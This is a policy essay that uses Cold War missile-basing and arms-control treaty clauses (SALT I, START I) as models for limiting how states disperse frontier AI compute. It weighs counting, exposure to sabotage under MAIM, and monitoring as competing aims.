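# Limits on Missile Basing as Models for Limiting the Dispersal of AI Compute

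## Why states spread out missiles, and why they might spread out compute

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits on their long-range nuclear missiles. Some of those limits restricted where a side could build new launch sites, where it could park road-mobile missiles, and how far those missiles could travel. A similar agreement on AI would restrict how widely a state could spread the computers behind its most capable models, or where it could move them. No government has signed such an agreement. The missile treaties are the closest precedent because their drafters faced a conflict that would also arise with compute. The owner of a valuable and vulnerable asset wants to scatter and hide it, while a rival who has agreed to a limit wants to be able to count it.

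### Why silos stopped being safe

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 km. Its rocket carries one or more nuclear warheads out of the atmosphere, and they fall on their targets about half an hour after launch. The Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980) is a public summary of some fifteen years of studies on where to put these missiles. It reports that the United States had about 1,000 ICBMs in 1980, along with about 650 missiles on submarines and about 350 B-52 bombers.

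The American ICBMs sat in silos. A silo is a fixed, hardened underground launcher designed to keep one missile usable if the enemy strikes first. Strategists call the share of a force they expect to survive such a strike its survivability. A silo's hardness is the blast pressure it can withstand, in pounds per square inch. Pressure drops with distance, so a warhead has to land very close to a hard silo to destroy it, and early missiles could not do that reliably.

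A textbook approximation shows how much accuracy mattered. Let R be the distance within which a given warhead destroys a given silo, and let C be the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half of all warheads land. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then

$$P = 1 - 0.5^{(R/C)^2}$$

When R equals C, a warhead has a 50% chance of destroying the silo. If better guidance halves C, the chance rises to about 94%, and a silo attacked with two such warheads survives roughly one time in 250. To get the same gain from a bigger explosion alone, the attacker would need about eight times the yield, because R grows only with the cube root of yield. Thicker concrete helps the defender by shrinking R, but guidance improved faster than concrete did.

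A first strike could favor the attacker only if its missiles carried several warheads as well as being accurate. If every missile carries one warhead and the attacker sends two warheads at each silo, the attacker uses two missiles to destroy one. With ten warheads on each missile, one missile threatens five silos, and 200 missiles threaten 1,000. The Department of Defense warned that the Soviet Union could soon fire two warheads at every American silo and still hold many thousands in reserve. The Department was arguing for a new missile, the MX, so its warning should be treated with some caution. American submarines and bombers would still have been able to retaliate, as the Department itself said, and in 1983 a presidential commission recommended putting the MX in existing silos after all.

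### Harden, move, or multiply the hiding places

A state whose silos are no longer safe can harden its launchers further, for instance by tunnelling into rock, but the other side can respond by making its missiles more accurate.

A state can also make its missiles mobile. The Department of Defense reviewed thirty basing concepts against eleven criteria, and the concepts included trucks, trains, barges, wide-body jets and dirigibles. A moving launcher gives the enemy no fixed point to aim at. But even a distant explosion can disable a truck, so the launchers have to stay far apart and the force needs a lot of land. Keeping the missiles at base and scattering them on warning takes less land, but there would be at most half an hour's warning, and a false alarm could send the missiles out into the open.

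The remaining choice is to build many more shelters than missiles and keep secret which ones are full. Under the Carter administration's plan, crews would have shuttled 200 MX missiles, each with ten warheads, among 4,600 shelters. An attacker who did not know where the missiles were would have had to fire at every shelter, using at least 4,600 warheads to destroy the 2,000 on the missiles. The Defense Department wanted an attack to use up more warheads than it destroyed, and wanted Soviet planners to be able to see that it would.

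Moving and hiding both work by keeping a missile's location from the enemy. Location is also what a treaty inspector would like to know.

### Why negotiators counted launchers

A missile 20 or 30 metres long fits inside a shed, whereas a silo takes months to dig in the open and cannot be moved. The negotiators of the 1970s therefore limited launchers, meaning silos and submarine tubes, and left the number of missiles in storage largely unrestricted. They had little choice, since neither side would yet admit inspectors to its missile bases. Each side instead checked compliance through national technical means (its own satellites and other remote sensors), without entering the other's territory.

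Such sensors are good at finding large, slow objects outdoors. Satellites could photograph silo fields, rail spurs and submarine yards when cloud didn't block their cameras, while radars and listening posts followed test flights. None of them could see through a roof, count the warheads under the nose cone of a missile in its silo, or track a truck continuously between satellite passes.

Later negotiators dealt with some of these gaps by agreeing on rules. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that first cut the two arsenals substantially, each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I)* (2022). The two sides also exchanged data on the number and location of their missiles and bombers, admitted inspectors at short notice, and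 promised not to interfere with each other's national technical means.

### What frontier compute consists of

Frontier compute means the AI chips that can train or run the most capable models, and the sites that house those chips. The chips come in several families, including NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases the conversion in its *AI Chip Owners* dataset on peak rates of 8-bit arithmetic, which makes one Google TPUv7 chip equal to about 2.3 H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory and networking, which also affect what a chip can do in practice.

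A data centre supplies its chips with electricity, cooling and very fast links to one another. Epoch AI treats neighbouring buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and, as a rule of thumb, lie less than 10 km apart. A data centre's boundary is less obvious than a silo's and partly a matter of definition, so anyone drafting a limit on sites would have to specify it.

Power is the usual measure of size. A site that draws one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) uses as much electricity as about a million American homes, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives a typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion goes on computing hardware. These were the largest known sites in late 2026, by Epoch AI's estimates:

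| Site | Owner | Power for computing hardware (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon (for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle (for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but has about 20% less computing capacity, so a limit in megawatts would restrict the two sites differently from a limit in chips. The power estimates are also imprecise. About 80% of Epoch AI's estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which gives a range of about 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2. The ranking of the largest sites also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, still listed New Carlisle first and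 Colossus 2 at about 946 MW.

Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its list of planned sites suggests somewhat slower growth from here, with Meta's Hyperion reaching about 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. No missile force grew nearly this fast during the treaty years.

Yet the largest sites hold only a minority of the world's AI chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported a July count of more than 60 very large sites, some unfinished, with a combined capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 27% of the AI compute deployed worldwide. Only three of the top 60 sites were in China. Taken at face value, the figures imply a world total near 44 million, of which the five sites in the table would hold about a tenth. Much of the world's AI compute is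 thus already spread out, but the capacity to run a million or more H100-equivalents in one place remains concentrated.

### Commercial reasons for using several sites

Companies have ordinary reasons to spread out, and the main one is electricity. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space of any single facility. The company had added more than 120,000 miles of fibre in a year to link its sites, and its *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites working on one training job. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* points out that linking regions also spreads the load over the grid, so the company does not depend on one region's power supply. Land is also a constraint. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the Abilene data centre alone needs a plot larger than 450 football pitches.

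Haste also encourages companies to spread out compute. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September that both companies were looking for facilities of 20 to 30 MW because their gigawatt projects were running late. Roughly fifty such sites would match the power of Colossus 2. Each would fall well below the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch normally starts tracking a site, and smaller sites are harder to detect.

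Latency, the delay that distance adds, can be a reason to spread out data centres so that they are closer to users. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a user 4,000 km from a data centre waits an extra 40 milliseconds for a round trip. That matters for live speech but hardly at all for a model that works on a problem for an hour. In training, chips exchange results constantly, so latency is a reason to keep them close together.

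### Strategic reasons, and MAIM

A state might also spread out its compute so that sabotage or attack could not stop all of it, or so that rivals could not keep track of it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a standoff that makes the first motive easier to picture, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The paper argues that great powers will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, because either its success or a loss of control would threaten the other great powers' survival, and that the expectation of sabotage deters such bids. In order of escalation, the measures range from espionage through covert tampering with training runs and open cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres or their power plants. The paper presents MAIM both as a description of the current situation and as a proposal for keeping the standoff stable, and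 critics dispute both.

A government that takes that threat seriously could consider the same options as a missile planner, but each has drawbacks for compute. Hardening looks like a poor option. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and push total spending into the several hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal insiders could still reach it. Chips can be moved by truck, but they are useless until they reach a building with power and cooling. Decoys are expensive. An MX missile shelter was essentially a concrete garage, whereas a data centre costs about $14 billion per gigawatt even without its computing hardware, so a fully fitted but empty one would cost about a third as much as a working one.

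The remaining option is to spread the chips over many real sites, which protects them less well than shelters would have protected missiles. Under the MX plan, an attacker would have had to spend more than it destroyed. A 25 MW data centre costs about $1.1 billion at Epoch's typical rate, and a conventional cruise missile costs a few million, so the attacker would spend far less than it destroyed however finely the owner divided the chips. Dispersal does force the attacker to strike more places, perhaps in more countries, which makes an attack slower and politically harder. It may do little against the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, such as cyberattacks, because fifty sites that run the same software and answer to the same staff share several weaknesses. American planners wanted missiles, submarines and bombers to have no weakness in common.

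Missile silos have no commercial use, so the other side could infer something about military intentions from a new one. A new 30 MW data centre could be a firm's response to a slow grid connection, a state's insurance against attack, or both, and these look alike from outside. Ownership makes the purpose even harder to judge, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. A limit on compute dispersal would therefore have to account for a great deal of dispersal done for ordinary commercial reasons.

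### The treaties in order

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 1972 | The two powers sign the SALT I agreements. One of them freezes the number of ICBM launchers for five years and bars new silos. |
| June 1979 | They sign SALT II, with equal ceilings on launchers and bombers. The United States never ratifies it. |
| September 1979 | President Carter chooses the shelter plan for the MX. |
| October 1981 | President Reagan cancels the shelters. |
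| 1986 | The first MX missiles enter service in existing silos. |
| July 1991 | The two powers sign START I. |
| September 1991 | President George H. W. Bush cancels a plan to put MX missiles on trains. |
| December 1994 | START I enters into force, after the Soviet Union has broken up. |
| December 2009 | START I expires. |
| April 2010 | The United States and Russia sign New START, which takes effect in February 2011. |
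| February 2023 | Russia suspends its participation in New START. |
| February 2026 | New START expires. |

New START has expired without a replacement, and as of December 2026 no treaty caps the long-range nuclear forces of the United States, Russia or China. President Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits while the two sides worked out a successor, but President Trump declined, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Just after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. The American government wants a new treaty to include China. China has little reason to agree, because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia each have more than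 5,000, as AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) explains. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no plans for arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

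## Deciding what a dispersal limit is meant to achieve

A government could object to a rival's scattered compute for three reasons: it may not know how many chips the rival has, be able to disable them in an emergency, or know what they are computing. A rule can resolve one of these concerns without resolving the other two. If a state puts its chips inside a mountain and lets inspectors count them, its rival learns the total but still cannot destroy them. If the state instead keeps them in ordinary buildings at published addresses and turns inspectors away, the rival could bomb them but would not know whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

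Each worry gives a dispersal limit a different purpose, and each purpose calls for a different kind of rule.

| Purpose | What the rival must be able to do | What the owner may still do | Typical rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Establish the total | Hide locations, harden sites | Declared totals, serial numbers, inspections |
| Exposure | Find a site and disable it | Refuse to say what the chips do | Known locations, no burying or hardening |
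| Monitoring | Learn what the chips are computing | Harden sites | Monitors wherever there are many chips |

### How START I let missiles hide and still counted them

Article VI of START I confined mobile missiles to declared areas so that each side could count the other's launchers. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, explains that this was necessary because movement made it hard to verify how many launchers a side had deployed. Article VI did not make the launchers easy targets, because a deployment area could be nearly as large as England and the launchers could leave it in an emergency.

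The treaty's concealment rules follow the same logic. Article IX(3) of the US Department of State's *START Treaty* text forbids concealment that impedes verification by national technical means, but exempts "cover or concealment practices at ICBM bases and deployment areas" and shelters against the weather. A Soviet crew could therefore park its launcher under trees and netting inside its deployment area without breaking the treaty.

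The ban did apply at test ranges, because START I counted a new type of missile as carrying at least as many warheads as the largest number its owner had tested it with. A side that hid its tests could have falsified the count for every missile of that type. Once a missile was in service, its position on a given day did not affect the total. Serial numbers on the missiles, monitors at factory exits and occasional displays of launchers in the open supported the count instead.

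### Why hidden missiles can make both sides safer

The argument for letting an enemy hide its missiles is that it gives both sides less reason to launch first in a crisis. If a state's missiles sit in silos that an enemy can destroy, its leaders have perhaps half an hour after a warning to launch them or risk losing them. The enemy knows this, expects an early launch, and so has a reason to strike first. If neither side can destroy the other's missiles, neither gains much by striking first, and both can wait to find out whether a warning was false.

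The best-known official version of this case is the *Report of the President's Commission on Strategic Forces* (1983). President Reagan had asked the commission, led by the retired general Brent Scowcroft, to recommend where to base American ICBMs. The commission agreed with the Defense Department that the silos were vulnerable. It argued that stability should be the main objective of both new weapons and arms control, and that each target should be made less valuable.

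The Commission's long-term remedy was a small missile with one warhead. Suppose a side has 1,000 warheads and an attacker sends two at each missile. If the warheads are on ten-warhead MX missiles, there are 100 targets and the attacker needs 200 warheads. If each warhead has its own missile, there are 1,000 targets and the attacker needs 2,000. Making the missiles mobile raises the number needed further. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Artful Compromise on Missiles*, the Commission wanted a missile of about fifteen tons in service by about 1992, thought that basing it in more than one way would help stability, and included hardened mobile launchers among the options.

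In its chapter on arms control, reprinted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2024), the Commission came close to recommending the opposite of a dispersal limit. It wanted treaties to encourage both sides to spread a given number of warheads over more launchers. It considered making deployments less vulnerable more important than cutting warheads quickly, and it warned against cuts that would leave too few launchers for the force to survive.

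The same Commission also recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos, and Reagan endorsed the whole package in a speech (Reagan Library, 1983). The Commission defended the silos by arguing that bombers and ICBMs protected each other. Missiles from Soviet submarines near the coast would reach American bomber bases well before ICBMs from the Soviet Union could reach the silos. If the Soviets launched both at once, the United States could fire its ICBMs after the first explosions. If the Soviets delayed the submarine missiles so that both landed together, most of the bombers on alert would already have taken off. This argument relies on a president ordering a nuclear launch within minutes, which survivable missiles were meant to make unnecessary.

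The United States ended up building little of this. The MX programme shrank from 200 missiles with survivable basing to 50 in vulnerable silos (Zwart 2012), and the government cancelled the small missile in 1992. Only the Soviet Union fielded mobile ICBMs, on roads and rails. American negotiators still agreed to let mobile missiles stay hidden, even though this mainly helped the Soviet Union.

### The case for keeping AI projects exposed

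Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Under MAIM, the expectation of sabotage deters states from racing to build superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Anything that protects a project from sabotage weakens that deterrent.

The paper argues that thoroughly protecting data centres is impractical. No current defence can protect one above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would be slow and expensive, and would take money away from chips. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling existing underground facilities, which are smaller. If the owner later needed ten times as many chips, refitting the site would be prohibitively difficult. Saboteurs could strike during the long construction, and a rival could still threaten other things the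 state valued.

The paper does not show the calculations behind its estimates of three to five times the usual construction time and several hundred billion dollars, so they are best read as rough judgements. For comparison, at Epoch AI's typical rate of $44 billion per gigawatt, $300 billion would buy nearly seven gigawatts of capacity above ground.

The paper argues that an agreement against burying data centres would be useful even though burying one is a bad idea, because mere rumours of fortification could convince a rival that a bid for dominance was under way. It therefore proposes "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications", modelled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. It also recommends placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would not kill many people, and allowing inspections, so that rivals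 could leave alone the data centres that only run consumer services.

None of this limits the number of sites. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, a reader defending MAIM suggested that states which valued mutual vulnerability might agree to centralise their compute as well as leave it unhardened. That would be a true dispersal limit, meant to keep compute vulnerable.

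### Treaties that limited protection

The ABM Treaty is a weaker precedent for the proposal than it first appears. A country with strong missile defences could strike first and then shoot down the few missiles its victim had left. The treaty limited such defences so that retaliation would still reach cities, and the threat of it would deter a first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues would instead expose the feared asset itself to attack before its owner had used it.

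The treaty did have one effect closer to what they have in mind, because interceptors can protect silos as well as cities. *Arms control and the MX*, a University of Southern California dissertation, recounts that the Nixon administration wanted both to negotiate limits on the Soviet threat and to defend its silos with the Safeguard system, but achieved neither. The agreements of the period allowed ICBMs to become more capable but constrained efforts to make them survivable. The dissertation presents this as a failure of American policy, which makes it an awkward precedent for anyone who wants to restrict protection on purpose.

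Article V(25) of START I appears to be a plain ban on protection. In it, each side undertakes "not to have underground facilities accessible to ballistic missile submarines". A submarine in a tunnel is hard to see and hard to bomb. Neither side claimed to have such a tunnel, but the Soviet Union had once been building three, which prompted the ban. In a separate agreed statement, the Soviet Union promised not to make those three accessible to waterborne craft of any size, including through a submerged entrance.

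The commentary published by the Federation of American Scientists, however, gives counting as the reason for V(25). Under START I, inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its owner had declared, and a side could have used the tunnels to evade those inspections. The treaty still let the same submarines hide at sea for months, where they were far safer from attack than in port. V(25) would therefore support a ban on underground data centres that inspectors could not check, but it does not support the idea that a rival should be able to destroy data centres.

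A better precedent for exposure is Article V(2), which banned mobile launchers for heavy ICBMs. The only heavy ICBM in service was the Soviet SS-18, which carried ten warheads. The treaty did allow the two sides to agree to put further single-warhead missiles on mobile launchers because, according to the commentary, such missiles represent a lesser threat. The commentary does not explain the ban on heavy ICBMs, but the ban kept the missile most useful for a first strike in silos at known locations.

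The Scowcroft Commission expected simple totals to last longer than such detailed rules on how each side built its forces, because nobody could foresee the rules' consequences. START I instead set detailed rules, with thirty paragraphs of them in Article V alone. New START dropped several dozen of START I's prohibitions and limits, and the Heritage Foundation criticised the change in *An Independent Assessment of New START*.

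### Whether exposure would work

A rival can sabotage an AI project only if it can find and understand it. AI policy researchers Wildeford and Delaney point out that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas a state might hide an AI project underground or spread it across several sites. Even if the project were in plain view, a rival might not be able to tell how dangerous its models were.

Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, develops this objection furthest. A government watching a rival might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a dash to superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a real breakthrough and do nothing. Arnold, a political scientist, doubts that counting chips and data centres would prevent either mistake, since progress also comes from better algorithms and better use of data. In January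 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built with much less infrastructure than its American competitors had. Progress may also come too fast for spies to follow, and they would struggle to cover many laboratories with many worksites.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) agree that poor visibility raises the risk of war, but reply that it would do so in any race to superintelligence, and that MAIM at least includes inspections and other measures to reduce the risk. This is a reasonable defence of MAIM, but their concession about visibility matters for anyone drafting a treaty clause. A ban on fortification would leave a rival facing many exposed sites with no way to know which of them to worry about, so the ban would need declarations and inspections alongside it.

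Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that states could agree on when to act. AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps too small for any one to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AIs carry out with full autonomy. Another critic, David Abecassis, objects that this process might finish within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections have it taking months to years, and that inspections could support earlier lines if necessary. They add that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has brought the grid down.

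An attack might also fail, or be too risky to attempt. Wildeford and Delaney note that the owner could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere, or distribute it so widely that no single strike mattered. The attacker would also risk retaliation, since in 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most AI companies have lax security, that the chip supply chain is fragile, and that frontier data centres are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They also say that critics wrongly hold MAIM to the standard of nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation and so requires the victim to know who attacked and to have weapons left. MAIM requires neither because it relies on attacking first.

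Their reply addresses burial but not dispersal, which is the more serious gap for a limit of this kind. They say that burying a frontier data centre is slow and expensive, but spreading chips among ordinary buildings is neither, and companies already do it for commercial reasons. If a developer can train a model across fifty sites and carry on after losing ten, a ban on underground construction leaves the developer with most of its protection.

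Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different doubt, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote and answer. The RAND group argues that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to stop its AI project, since it loses the project whether it gives in or is attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to continue, because it could steer that state towards less dangerous methods and would force it to spend money on protection instead of research. A state that fortified its project despite warnings would also reveal its intentions. The RAND group also calls the threat unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this description better fits the pursuit of total dominance.

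The point about revealed intentions applies better to bunkers than to dispersal. Few companies would bury a gigawatt data centre for commercial reasons, so a rival that found one could infer something about the intentions behind it. The rival could learn almost nothing from finding fifty small data centres, unless a treaty had already defined how much dispersal was normal.

Wildeford and Delaney also describe an alternative in which the United States hardens its projects, hides their progress and threatens massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines, and it would preserve the chance of a decisive American victory. Hendrycks and Khoja think a race between opaque, heavily hardened projects would be likely to cause panic. Much of this disagreement is about whether one side could tolerate the other's victory.

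The right aim for a dispersal limit also depends on what kind of asset frontier compute is. The Scowcroft Commission wanted missiles to survive because they were meant for retaliation, and an enemy who left them alone had little to fear from them. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, where the danger is that the work will be completed. If frontier compute resembles that programme, protecting it makes a crisis worse. If states come to depend on it for their defence, as they depend on missiles, exposed data centres would tempt an attacker just as vulnerable silos did. A data centre could well serve both roles, since it can train a new model one month and run military systems the next.

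### Monitoring what the chips do

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, gives priority to monitoring. Its draft agreement would bring AI chips together at declared sites so that monitors could check their use. Monitors could do this whether or not a rival could bomb the sites. A bunker would therefore work as well as an exposed building, and its few entrances might make it harder to steal a model.

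Dispersal matters to MIRI because monitors have to work at particular places. According to figures Liang reports, monitors at the sixty or so largest data centres would cover only about 27% of the world's AI compute. A state could also divide one large cluster among buildings too small to fall under the agreement. A dispersal limit meant to help monitoring therefore needs a low size threshold more than a cap on the number of sites.

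Monitoring what chips have been doing is also far harder for inspectors than counting them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall a problem from an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but permitted another, the SS-25, that looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable measurement that would reveal in advance whether an AI system was dangerous, and they judge that methods for examining a model's inner workings are still too immature for experts to accept the results as proof.

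Hendrycks and colleagues favour monitoring too, mainly so that rivals could tell threatening projects from harmless ones. They suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine code on site and report only whether it complied, without exposing trade secrets to human visitors. This would help with a problem Arnold identifies in ordinary espionage, where the access a state needs to judge a rival's progress also lets it copy the rival's work.

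The two purposes conflict, however, when a government decides which sites to declare. Rivals could use a list of monitored sites to choose targets, so a government that expects sabotage has a reason to leave out its most important sites. A promise never to attack declared sites would remove that reason, but MAIM depends on the threat of attack.

### A test for a draft clause

A drafter can test what a clause is good for by asking which purpose it would still serve if the other side hid everything the clause allows it to hide. The test covers only legal hiding, because illegal hiding is a matter for verification. The first two rows below apply the test to START I, and the rest apply it to simple clauses that someone might propose for compute.

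| Clause | What the owner could legally hide | Purpose it would still serve |
|---|---|---|
| START I's rules for mobile missiles, with Article IX(3) | Where each launcher is within its deployment area | Counting |
| No tunnels for missile submarines (Article V(25)) | Where each submarine is at sea | Counting |
| No underground data centres | Which ordinary buildings contain AI chips | None |
| At most 20 data centres, all declared and above ground | How many chips each contains and what they do | Exposure |
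| Declare every AI chip and let inspectors count them | What the chips do | Counting |
| Train large models only where monitors are present | Chips elsewhere, officially for other work | None |
| Keep all but small numbers of AI chips at monitored sites | Very little at those sites | Monitoring and counting |

START I's count was reliable only in normal times, because Article XIV let either side declare an operational dispersal of unlimited length and suspend inspections until it ended.

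The ban on underground data centres fails on its own because an attacker cannot strike a building it has not identified. Owners would also have to declare their sites. The rule on training is inadequate too, because monitors could confirm that the training they observed was permitted but could not rule out a second run on chips they were not allowed to see. To close that gap, a monitoring agreement has to restrict where chips may be, even though its purpose is to control how they are used.

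Data centres are also harder than mobile missiles to count without leaving them exposed to attack. A crew could display its launcher for a satellite and then drive it back under the trees, but a data centre stays where the inspectors counted its chips. An owner who wanted to comply and still be safe from attack would have to harden the site. If the treaty also forbids hardening, it will leave the site exposed, even if the drafters only wanted a count.

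## Freezing the number of sites: the SALT I ban on new silos

The simplest way to limit dispersal is a freeze, in which each side keeps the sites it has and builds no more. The United States and the Soviet Union froze their missile silos in 1972 under the Interim Agreement, which was half of SALT I. The agreement ran for five years and relied on satellites instead of inspectors to check compliance. As far as American intelligence could tell, the Soviet Union started no new missile silos in that time. But both sides put many more warheads into the silos they already had, and a freeze on data centres would similarly leave each side free to add chips to its existing ones.

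### The clauses

Article I of the *Interim Agreement* (1972, Federation of American Scientists' copy) barred each side from starting "construction of additional fixed land-based" ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972. The ban covered silos and open launch pads but exempted test and training launchers, which the two sides agreed not to increase significantly. They signed on 26 May and agreed to act from that day as if the agreement were in force, so neither could start building new launchers in the five weeks before July.

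Each side could finish launchers that were under active construction at signing. In its letter sending the agreement to President Nixon, the State Department (1972) added that neither side could resume work on launchers if it had previously suspended their construction.

Article II barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles, or for types dating from before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy missiles such as the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile and the one that most worried American planners. The two sides also agreed not to enlarge silos "significantly" when modernising them, which they understood as an increase of more than 10–15% in the existing dimensions. Within these limits, Article IV let them replace old missiles with new ones.

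The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* commentary points out that the freeze in effect barred moving silos too, because an owner can move one only by digging another elsewhere, which Article I prohibited. None of the agreement's articles mentions relocation, but SALT II added a separate promise not to relocate fixed launchers. A compute freeze would need that separate promise from the start, because an owner can truck its chips to an existing building without any construction.

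### Why the totals were unequal

The agreement gives no total for ICBM launchers. The American government used its own count of Soviet silos, which included those still under construction.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, May 1972 | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, without trade-ins | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, if older launchers are retired one for one | 710 | 950 |
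| Heavy bombers (not limited) | about 450 | about 190 |

The agreement allowed the Soviet Union some 2,358 missile launchers on land and at sea, and the United States 1,710. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), which the office of Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, prepared for the Moscow summit, explains why the United States accepted the lower total. The United States had no plans to build more land-based missiles, and even with maximum effort its next class of submarine would not be ready until 1978 or 1979. Meanwhile, the Soviet ICBM force grew during the talks from around 1,000 to around 1,500, at some 200 a year, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. A freeze would therefore stop a Soviet programme without stopping an American one. The notes also cite the American lead in warheads and bombers, neither of which the agreement limited.

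These talking points were written to persuade critics, but they include the concession that the Soviets might not have intended to build more ICBMs anyway. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet negotiator, argued that the larger Soviet allowance for submarines only partly made up for America's submarine bases abroad and the submarines of its NATO allies. The American side rejected this reasoning but still signed the agreement.

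A similar bargain for compute seems hard to reach. In 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers and was still building them, and it gave up further growth but kept its lead in numbers. American companies have most of the largest AI sites and are building more, so a freeze would block more of their planned construction than anyone else's. But it would also hold China to three of the top 60 sites, and China has no lead in chips to offset that, whereas the United States had a lead in warheads to offset its fewer launchers. SALT II replaced the unequal totals with equal ceilings, initially 2,400 launchers and bombers on each side. Equal ceilings on AI sites would let China build while American companies waited or closed sites, which the United States would find hard to accept while it is ahead.

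The talks began in November 1969 and took thirty months, which also affected the numbers that the two sides eventually froze. If the capacity of the largest AI site kept doubling every seven months, it would grow nearly twentyfold during talks of that length. Negotiators of an AI agreement would probably need a temporary standstill from the start of talks, whereas the SALT I freeze began only when the agreement was signed in 1972.

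### What satellites could settle

Article V required each side to verify the other's compliance with its own national technical means and forbade interference with them. A side could not, for example, disable a satellite that was watching its silos. Deliberate concealment that impeded verification was also banned, but neither side had to change its existing building and repair practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so.

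A freeze suited satellite monitoring because the main task was to detect new digging. Satellites could also track work at individual launchers. When the Soviet Union retired old launchers to make room for submarine missiles, the CIA's *Report of DCI SAL Steering Group on Soviet Dismantling and Destruction of Older ICBM Launchers* judged that the Soviets had fully dismantled at least 39 of the 67 launchers due by early October 1976. Work was essentially complete at sites with another 20 launchers, but crews had not removed all the parts.

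Satellites were worse at showing what a hole was for. In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviets digging silos of a new design at existing missile fields. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978) put the number at about 150 and listed features they reportedly shared with missile silos, including a cylindrical shape, doors that could blow away and similar suspension equipment. If the new silos were for missiles, they violated Article I. The Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch control centres for crews commanding the missiles nearby.

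President Ford's National Security Council (1975) discussed the silos in March 1975. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, said that the Soviets might be able to strip one out and install a missile in six months. Each group had one such silo, so converting them all could add about 150 missiles, or 9%, to the Soviet total at signing. General George Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that they were disguised launchers, because the Soviets were also paying for tunnels, underground buildings and a great deal of electronics. Colby's deputies had always believed the silos were control centres, but Colby admitted that nobody could prove the Soviets would never use them as launchers. Ford asked whether the United States would detect a six-month conversion, but the reply is blacked out in the released minutes.

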